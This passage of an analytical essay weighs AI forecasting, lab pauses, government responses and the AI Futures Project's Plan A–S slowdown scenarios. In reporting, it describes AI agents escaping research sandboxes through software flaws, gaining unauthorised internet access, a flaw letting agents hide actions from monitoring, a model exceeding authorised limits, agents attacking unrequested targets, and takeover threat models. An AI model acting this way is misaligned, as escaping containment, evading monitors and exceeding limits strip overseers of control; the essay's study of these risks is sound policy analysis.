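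### How much of its lead a laboratory would give up

Most surveys ask what AI will do to people rather than what the people in charge of AI will do. Kokotajlo asked the second kind of question during a talk to about a hundred people, some 40 percent of whom worked at leading AI companies. As Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* reported in August 2026, he asked how many months ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would voluntarily give up to develop AI more safely. The typical answers were about three months and a third of the lead.

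That would give safety researchers one extra month, while in Bostrom's models the best pause often lasts a few months to a few years. If the guesses are right, a leading company would slow down much less than it could.

This evidence is anecdotal, since Kokotajlo described the vote on a podcast and there is no published count. The audience had come to hear a well-known critic of the industry, and they voted by show of hands, so they could see how others voted. His account also doesn't separate the company employees from the rest, and few employees decide how their company would use a lead. Researchers could ask senior staff the same two questions in an anonymous survey. They would also need to ask how the answers would change if a law required every company to slow down, because the audience was guessing only what a company would do voluntarily.

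### Why one probability says nothing about agency

A single probability already includes a guess about what people will do, so it helps to ask conditional questions. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a forecast would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. Suppose two experts each give a 20 percent chance of losing control of AI. The first thinks the chance is 20 percent whatever governments do. The second thinks it is 5 percent with a treaty and 35 percent without one, and considers a treaty as likely as not. A survey that asked only for the overall probability would miss their disagreement about whether a treaty would reduce the risk.

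Two experts can also disagree greatly about the danger but agree on how much a treaty would reduce it. For example, one expert's estimate might fall from 60 to 40 percent with a treaty and the other's from 25 to 5, a drop of 20 percentage points in both cases.

Some public estimates give the risk of extinction under only one policy scenario. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Without his estimate for a world with those measures, readers can't tell how much he thinks they would help. The same source reports estimates of about 50 percent from Irving, with no date or condition, and more than 10 percent within a decade from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic. The three estimates differ in their time frames and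 conditions, so averaging them makes little sense.

Asking for estimates of the risk both with and without a treaty can still mislead, because the two situations may differ in other ways. In this invented example, a treaty always halves the risk, but governments are much more likely to sign one when AI looks alarming.

| How AI looks | Chance of this | Chance that governments sign | Risk without a treaty | Risk with a treaty |
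|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 50% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Reassuring | 50% | 10% | 4% | 2% |

A forecaster who knows all this should put the risk at 18 percent if governments sign the treaty and about 11 percent if they do not. The treaty appears to raise the risk because a signature is evidence that AI looked alarming. Surveys can avoid this confusion by asking experts to keep the state of the technology fixed and change only the policy.

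### Surveys that compare two courses of action

In the one question that comes close to this topic, AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about humanity's prospects over the next five years. In the latest results, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in October 2026 almost four in ten of 103 researchers wanted to slow the most advanced systems. This is weak evidence that opinion has moved, because the sample was small and the question was different.

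*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, first if business continued as usual and then if people adopted pragmatic mitigations. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than extinction.

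Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance above 10 percent. With mitigations, they gave only five a chance that high: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts' estimates fell for every risk with mitigations, but none fell below 5 percent.

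This is better evidence about agency than any single probability, because the same experts judged both cases. They evidently think ordinary precautions would help within five years. But the number of risks that cross a line is a poor measure of how much the precautions would help. A drop from 11 to 9 percent takes a risk off the list, but a much larger drop from 40 to 12 percent does not. Experts who have just read about a set of precautions may also feel obliged to give a lower number.

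The comparison assumes that somebody adopts the mitigations, and the experts did not expect the people most at risk to do so. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

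## What companies and governments have done so far

In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and governments had to decide how fast AI should advance, and what they did can be compared with what scenario writers had assumed. The comparison is easier for laws and treaties, which are public, than for research and training, where outsiders often have to rely on a company's own account.

### The expected plateau

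AI-Fizzle and the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau both depend on AI progress leveling off. Progress had sped up by the autumn of 2026, at least at Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks, from August to October, reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

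The published part relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main result, which is that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure of 1.9 depends on how METR calculates it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods, and 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Even 1.1 would mean that progress had not slowed. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha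 puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's reservations: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the earlier pace was a fifth below the long-run trend, for example, 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

Released models alone show less of this acceleration. Anthropic's document for Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that the company had not released. A government that waits for public models to reach some threshold will therefore react late.

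METR's time horizons also show rapid progress, but they have become harder to measure. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reports that the length of software task its models can complete rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. It says this length now doubles about every four months, where it used to double every seven. Anthropic says its models can "reliably" complete these tasks, which is generous because the measure requires success in only about half of attempts. METR warned in May that its present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A 12-hour horizon that doubles every four months passes that limit in less than two months, so the trend may have continued through the rest of 2026, but that can't be confirmed with this measure.

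METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though a plateau could come later. It said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the review.

### AI's share of AI research

*AI 2027* and the Centre's Take-off scenario both assume that AI takes over most AI research. So far, AI has made the researchers faster. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause Anthropic's speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, for example, it would have risen by only 20 percent without AI. METR considers the 80 percent figure very uncertain and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

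People still direct AI development at Anthropic. Most of the speedup comes from researchers using models as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, though there are some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

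Anthropic measures the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", and reported in September that it had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. This share includes work that people still supervise, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The share is also a poor measure of how fast the research is progressing, since Claude could lead a quarter of the projects without leading any that determine how good the next model is. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Those dates deserve little confidence, because the measure is new and there are only six months of data.

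Other internal figures are more dramatic than METR's. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Anthropic also said that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in earlier years, but Tom's Hardware notes that the company calls lines of code a poor proxy and thinks the figure almost certainly overstates the gain. In another Anthropic study, models chose a better next research step than the human had in 64 percent of 129 cases, but the company had picked cases where the human's choice left room for improvement.

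A large gain for individuals can produce a much smaller one for the company. Suppose AI makes 55 percent of the research work 12 times as fast and the other 45 percent stays at its old speed. Research overall would then go about twice as fast, and even if AI did its part instantly, it would go only 2.2 times as fast. To speed it up further, AI would have to take over some of the remaining work, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

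An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner, so a faster pace alone isn't enough. Suppose a year of progress raises the pace of research from 1 to 2. If each later year adds half as much as the last, the pace rises to 2.5, then 2.75, and never exceeds 3. If the pace instead doubles every year, it reaches 16 after three more years. Anthropic's one doubling is consistent with both. Mowshowitz puts the company several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, although the scenario's graders had found slower progress than predicted in 2025. Both assessments could be right, since most of the acceleration came after October of that year, but neither establishes how soon the next doubling will come.

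If a company has promised extra precautions once AI speeds up its research past some level, how it describes that speedup matters. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. A threshold is much less useful if the company it would restrain also measures whether it has been crossed, and the result can fall on either side.

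### Pauses at the laboratories

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the race model, in which a team with a close rival has the most reason to take risks.

Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work several times in the following months. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment it was meant to run in. According to Axios, the pause lasted two weeks and applied to reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) for systems that OpenAI planned to deploy. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.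 Anthropic said that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies' agents had taken real-world actions that violated their instructions.

OpenAI stopped again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of AI agents broke out of OpenAI's research environments by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

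This pause improved security but did not settle whether the systems were safe. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a separate review. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

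OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Cancelling a release protects the public from a model and costs the company sales, but the company can still use the model in its own research. In *AI 2027*, most of the danger comes from such internal use.

All of these decisions followed an incident or a worrying test, but the next one apparently did not. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted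 the delay.

The delay will last at least six weeks, and Amodei said he would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others are following. Anthropic now makes about as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in 12, but it will lose less than that because smaller-scale research continues.

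Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay to investors in October, before its shares began trading on 19 November, and it kept releasing products throughout the autumn. The critic still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the prospectus better evidence than the essay, but the prospectus does not show how much the delay costs or whether Anthropic could have started on time anyway.

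Anthropic has also begun an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Researchers keep using the older model during the wait, so if the new one would make them 10 percent faster, Anthropic loses about a day and a half of progress. If the new model would double their speed, Anthropic loses two weeks of progress. The rule therefore has little effect now and would restrain Anthropic most if AI research began to accelerate very quickly. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

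### Pressure from insiders and the public

In *AI 2027*, people outside the committee have almost no influence by the time it votes. Employees of the leading laboratories have tried to influence events at an earlier stage, with an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune reports that some people in the industry saw the summer pauses as a direct result of the letter. One of them, the OpenAI employee roon, quoted earlier, asked whether the pauses were a success story for the letter and hoped that next time the companies would act before a loss of control.

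The incidents alone might have led to the same pauses, so the timing is weak evidence for the letter's influence. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining is slightly stronger evidence, since apparently no incident prompted it. But the company had made that decision by late October. At that time it was preparing to sell shares and already had its own evidence that AI was speeding up its research, so its employees' views were at most one consideration among several.

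In September, Amodei took up the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was speeding up its own development, and a group of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He argued that an extra year or two of study could now greatly reduce the risk.

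His essay led to promises and some action. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with it. Anthropic promised to work with embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists with access similar to an employee's, and has since begun doing so. But a chief executive has far more power than an ordinary employee, so his success is poor evidence of what other insiders can do.

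Employees may have more influence when they choose where to work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says that after a few of these conversations, the other companies became much more interested in those practices. This is his own account, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because it helps them fit in at Anthropic. Still, Amodei's account suggests that staff can have some effect without a vote on the company's decisions, as long as laboratories need them. If AI took over the research, they would lose this influence, as workers do in gradual disempowerment.

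In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who says some people in Silicon Valley would like an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop by themselves. Cases where the wider public has provided that force are harder to find. Polls show widespread concern, and Lotz reports growing calls in Washington for new restrictions as the balance of power there is about to shift, but none of the pauses followed a vote or a law.

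### Governments and rivals

The American government has mostly asked AI companies to police themselves. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Amodei says the accord also recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

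American states have passed binding laws. California's SB 53 includes some of the risk-assessment rules that Anthropic had long supported, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws do not limit how fast a company may improve its models. The European Union has a broader AI law, but in July 2026 it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

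Amodei's second essay proposes a federal law with mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and a measured pace for all frontier development. UA.News reports that a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Amodei wants states to still be able to adopt stricter rules in most areas, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. The law would apply to his own company, Anthropic, which makes the proposal more credible. However, it would also prevent rivals from speeding up while Anthropic slowed down.

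OpenAI replied within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, written with Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The heads of two leading rivals were now asking for limits on their own industry during a public dispute over handover, though neither proposal is law.

The United States and China have set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents, according to September statements from both governments quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews. Officials in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had asked for such a channel to Beijing, and the two governments created this one before a crisis as large as the one in the exercise. It could help a president find out whether a cyberattack was deliberate, if the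 other side knows and is willing to say.

The September statements left out important details. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet on 18 and 19 November, the investor Stephen Wu asked what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought anything like an arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The agreement is evidence that the two rivals can cooperate on AI to some extent, but it falls far short of the binding multilateral treaty in the Centre for Future Generations' set of scenarios.

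### From short pauses to a long slowdown

In June 2026 the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, partly because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Musk's company, SpaceXAI, later endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, and two laboratories paused some of their work. Giansiracusa could still be right about the industry as a whole, since a company gives up much less by endorsing a slowdown than by taking part in one.

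OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days. Amodei wants an extra year or two, and Bostrom's models also often support a much longer pause. The difference in length matters because a company can lose 11 days more easily than it can lose its lead. A slowdown to study alignment may also lack the natural end that a pause to fix a known fault has. And one company can pause without checking on its rivals, but in a long slowdown each company would need to know that the others were complying. Anthropic has recognised this need. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that the company wanted to help build the systems "that a credible slowdown or pause would require". For these reasons, OpenAI's short pauses do not show that the whole industry could agree to a long slowdown.

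The short pauses also do not show that a long slowdown is impossible. The companies acted without a law that bound their rivals, and Amodei says that some kinds of coordination between them are legally difficult without government support. The fact that they did not stop for a year under those conditions is weak evidence of what they would do if a law or a verified agreement, like the one the AI Futures Project proposed in July, applied to everyone. The incidents so far have caused limited damage, and a worse one might change what voters and governments will accept.

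| Assumption | Scenario families that rely on it | What the record shows | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress will stall | AI-Fizzle, Enduring Complementarity, Plateau | Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | Good against a stall by late 2026; weak for later years |
| AI will take over AI research | *AI 2027*, Take-off, other intelligence explosions | AI speeds up the research, but people still direct it | Moderate for the speed-up; weak for an acceleration that sustains itself |
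| Laboratories will not slow down on their own | Race models, Arms Race, determinist arguments | Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause; it and OpenAI later made short or partial pauses, mostly after incidents | Good that short pauses happen; almost none about long ones |
| Insiders and the public cannot move events | The committee vote in *AI 2027*, Take-off, rule by a few | Pauses and promises followed an employees' letter and a chief executive's essay | Weak, because the incidents could explain the pauses |
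| Governments will not act, or rivals cannot agree | Race models, Arms Race, determinist arguments | State laws, a voluntary accord and a US-China channel exist, but no binding limit on pace | Good that governments can take modest steps; weak on whether they would restrain development |

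## Choosing a strategy across several futures

The companies have paused only briefly and the governments have taken only modest steps, so anyone who wants to affect the outcome still has to choose what to work on. A treaty, a stricter national law and better safety research at one company would each help in some futures and achieve little in others.

### From a set of futures to a decision

One approach is to estimate how well each option would do in each future, weight those estimates by the probability of each future, and pick the option with the best average. Another is to look for a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across many futures. This doesn't require precise odds. A third is to focus on the future where one has the most influence, even if it isn't the most likely.

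In a hypothetical example, a foundation can fund one of three projects. The table shows how many percentage points each project would add to the chance of a good outcome.

| Project | AI stalls (30% likely) | Race (60%) | Treaty (10%) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment for inspecting data centres | 0 | 0 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Technical staff for governments | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2.9 |
| Safety research at a company | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2.6 |

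The inspection equipment has the highest average even though it helps only in the least likely future. A foundation that prepared only for the most likely future, the race, would choose the safety research, which has the lowest average. But if a treaty is 5 percent likely and a race 65 percent, the equipment's average gain drops to 1.5 points, while the government staff's drops only from 2.9 to 2.8. The staff are the robust choice because a foundation with little idea of how likely a treaty is gives up almost nothing by choosing them.

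The foundation's own influence can change the answer again. Perhaps only former nuclear inspectors could make equipment worth 30 points, and anyone else's would be worth 10. A foundation without such people should then avoid inspection work. This is the probability calculation done for one actor, since it multiplies the chance of a future by the difference that actor could make there. It suits people who know their own skills better than the odds of a treaty, but it tempts them to overrate the futures in which they would be important.

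### Preparations and triggers

Sarma and colleagues, whose RAND review was mostly drafted by language models under researchers' direction, lean towards robust strategies. They recommend that governments hire technical experts, learn to test AI systems, track trends in capability and set up forums for international coordination. These measures would be useful whether AI transforms the economy in 2030 or 2050, and even if a completely different kind of AI does it.

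They also question a common argument for acting early, that preparing too late could be disastrous while preparing too early wastes only some money. They reply that acting early can also do harm, though the harm is harder to see. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions never attempted. Taken to an extreme, the argument would justify almost any spending on precautions.

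Sarma and colleagues therefore want some decisions to wait until certain evidence triggers them. They would tie security rules to what AI can do, and help for workers to what happens in the job market. In two of their examples, planners would stop assuming that AGI is far away if AI completed software projects of several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research.

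Both triggers would be hard to apply at present, because METR's tasks are too short for the first and outsiders mostly depend on companies' own reports for the second. A trigger also has to come early enough to leave time to act. Suppose legislators want a law in force before AI can do 160-hour projects, about a month of human work, and need 18 months to pass it. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, it will grow about 23-fold while they work, so they would have to start when AI can handle seven-hour tasks. By Anthropic's figures, its models had passed seven hours by March 2026.

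In 2025, MIRI compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI, and recommended one of them along with a preparation that would be useful in several futures. Governments might let companies continue under light regulation. The United States might run a national project to reach superintelligence first. Rival states might deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. Or countries might build an off switch and use it for a long halt. MIRI thinks only the off switch and halt would keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low.

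Its case for building the switch depends only partly on that judgement, because being able to monitor AI development and stop it where necessary would also help against terrorism and dangerous rivalry between states. A halt is a much bigger bet, because it gives up benefits of AI in every future, including any in which alignment turns out to be easy. Building the switch is also risky, because a government able to shut down any AI project could use that power against domestic opponents.

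### The deal in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, compares whole strategies in the most detail. Thomas Larsen led the work, and his five co-authors include Kokotajlo, Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. They prefer Plan A, a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. In their scenario, AI would have fully automated AI research in 2030 without the deal.

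The group calls Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It doesn't expect governments to carry out the plan, but it predicts what would follow if they did. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the story, while everyone else behaves as they naturally would, even if that means trying to thwart America. The story can therefore assume the American offer, but China's acceptance needs defending. Alexander argues that China would accept because Beijing has similar worries about losing control, and because an enforced tie suits the side that is behind.

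Hamamoto's business column *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) summarises the timeline year by year. The last column of this table adds who makes the main decisions.

| Year | What happens in Plan A | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes a transparency law that changes little | American legislators |
| 2028 | AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election | American voters |
| 2029 | The two powers declare their chips and pause new training; most other countries join them | Two governments, then a consortium |
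| 2030 | Research resumes, in public and under common rules | The consortium |
| 2032–33 | The economy grows by about 50% in a year, and fees on computing and robots pay for a "citizen's dividend" | Governments |
| 2035 | AI matches the best human experts in every field, and developers stop making it more capable | The consortium |
| 2040 | Regulators loosen the limits, and work towards superintelligence resumes | Regulators, then increasingly AI systems |

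Neither government has to trust the other. In the first year, the owners of large data centres and their suppliers publish their chip purchases and sales, analysts from many countries check the records, and each government inspects the other's sites. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of the world's AI computing power. People can keep using existing models, and devices in the data centres confirm that nobody is training new ones.

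From 2030, the consortium follows four principles. It slows down whenever it needs more confidence in safety, makes almost all AI research public, lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and keeps progress reversible by relying on larger data centres rather than better algorithms. It prefers data centres because people can switch them off but cannot recall an algorithm once it has leaked.

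The two powers also deliberately make their computing vulnerable. China builds new data centres in Canada, and America builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, America and Canada would try to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy its chips to keep them out of American hands. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed. A government that considered cheating would therefore expect to lose much of its computing power, though this deters cheating only if each side believes the other would carry out the threat.

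Alexander gives several reasons not to stretch the slowdown over 50 years. International agreements may not last that long. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but those limits ended in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Someone might also train a dangerous AI on hidden chips, and the group calculates that it would take more than ten years for this to give the AI's owner a decisive advantage. Better technology might eventually let a university laboratory do what now takes a giant data centre. A longer wait would also leave people exposed for longer to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help to prevent.

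During the pause that starts in 2035, AI systems at the level of top human experts work on alignment in heavily guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies monitor them. Safety at this stage depends on containing the systems, because nobody yet knows whether they have the right goals. Alexander says the same methods would not contain a true superintelligence.

Under Plan A, people hand so many institutions and so much equipment to AI in 2040 that they could no longer shut it all down. Alexander expects people to keep making everyday policy, while aligned AI systems get the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. The plan gives people ten more years of control, then ends in a deliberate, largely permanent handover. Someone who rejects handover, as Amodei says he does, could support Plan A through the 2030s but oppose its ending.

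The extra control is also shared unevenly. America gets 35 percent of computing power and robots, China 20 percent, and all other countries together 45 percent, most of it for nuclear powers and countries with data centres or chip factories. Alexander describes those countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". American adults receive a dividend of $45,000 each in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, while people elsewhere receive an average of $1,200 and $9,000 in those years. The AI Futures Project calls this gap a concession to political reality and does not claim it is fair.

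### The rival plans

The main alternatives all branch off in 2029. In Plan B, the president merges the leading American laboratories into one project and sabotages China's AI programme to gain time for safety work. America won't admit foreign inspectors, so other countries cannot check what it is doing. Cyberattacks give way to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to AI systems and escalating towards war. The group thinks a well-run Plan B might gain more time than Plan C, but it fears that a government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

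In Plan C, the leading company gives up part of its lead to work on safety. The president spends a year seeking an agreement, which fails because China insists on verifying it and America refuses to let Chinese inspectors in. The company pauses on the verge of fully automated research, but its rivals soon catch up and it resumes. A variant called C+ adds domestic regulation that slows development by at least two months.

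Plan D is a race at nearly full speed, with at least 1 percent of resources going to safety. AI makes software research 5 times as fast as today in early 2030 and 10,000 times as fast a year later. The group calls this plan "atrocious" for three reasons. Companies would probably lose control of their systems. If they kept control, a chief executive or president could use obedient AI to become a dictator. And countries that expected to be dominated might start a world war first.

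Plan S is an indefinite halt. Governments track the chips and ban research into better algorithms, but people can still use the existing models. By the end of 2030, the agreement covers 99 percent of AI computing power and every factory that makes advanced chips. AI research becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and covert projects advance at less than a tenth of the earlier pace. The group says this might be better than Plan A. It also grants that a halt is simpler, so well-meaning regulators who know little about AI would be less likely to spoil it.

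The choice between Plan A and Plan S depends largely on how long a deal could last and how hard alignment is. A deal with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year has a 57 percent chance of lasting the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, but only a 28 percent chance of lasting 25 years. At 2 percent a year, those chances are 80 and 60 percent. For someone who thinks alignment will take 25 years, an 11-year deal would be too short even if it were certain to hold. The AI Futures Project expects a halt to collapse within about a decade and start another race. It also expects less alignment research to be completed by then than under Plan A, because researchers would have had only older models to study.

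People also disagree about what to do with the extra time. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader suggested using a long halt to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide whether to build superintelligence at all. One of the group's members replied that substantially raising everyone's intelligence would probably take more than 60 years, and that a small number of enhanced people might just race faster.

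### What the estimates imply

Lifland estimated how each plan would turn out if someone attempted it starting in early 2029. Hamamoto reports these estimates from the project's supplement "Comparing Possible Plans", along with the odds that five of the six authors gave each plan of happening.

| Plan | From automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that the plan happens |
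|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leader gives up part of its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: indefinite halt | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | Counted under "other" |

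The 42 percent applies only if somebody attempts Plan A, though Hamamoto first reported it as the team's estimate of the plan's chance of success. The chance that Plan A happens and leads to a great future is between about 1 and 6 percent. The gap between the two outcome columns shows that even under Plan A, Lifland sees a 30 percent chance that people avoid a takeover but still miss a great future, for instance because a few of them seize power.

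Plans C and D differ in length by only about five weeks, but Lifland puts the chance of avoiding a takeover 15 percentage points higher under C. Most of that improvement presumably comes from how seriously the leading company takes safety and how much it spends on it. Plan C requires only a modest slowdown, of at least a month, so the one month that Kokotajlo's audience expected a leading company to give up would just qualify.

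These figures allow a comparison between trying to change which future arrives and preparing for a bad one. If a campaign moved 5 points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the overall chance of avoiding a takeover would rise by 0.05 × (72 − 25), or about 2.4 points. If Plan D has a 37.5 percent chance of happening, the middle of the estimated range, raising its success rate from 25 to about 31 percent would add the same amount. Achieving that gain by moving probability from Plan D to Plan C would take about 16 points instead of 5.

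Aiming for a great future, which is a stricter goal than avoiding takeover, favours Plan A somewhat more. The same shift of 5 points adds 1.6 points to the chance of a great future. People working within Plan D would have to raise its chance of a great future from 10 to about 14 percent to match that, an improvement of more than two fifths, while matching the shift's effect on takeover takes an improvement of only a quarter. Safety research might achieve the smaller improvement without the larger, because it could keep an AI obedient without stopping its owner from becoming a dictator.

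Weighting by probability also shows how much each scenario contributes to the overall chance of avoiding a takeover. At the middle of each range, Plan D contributes about 9 percentage points and Plan A about 6, because Plan D is so much more likely. The midpoints aren't any single author's estimates, but the result doesn't depend on precise values. Ignoring the race because its prospects are poor therefore means overlooking one of the main ways people survive on these estimates.

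### Greenblatt's two positions

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) ranks strategies by how much political will they need and how much time they give safety researchers. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows ten years. In Plan B, the American government secures one to three years, and in Plan C, the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power, and in Plan E there is not even such a team. Greenblatt's estimate of the risk of AI takeover rises from 7 percent in Plan A to 75 percent in Plan E.

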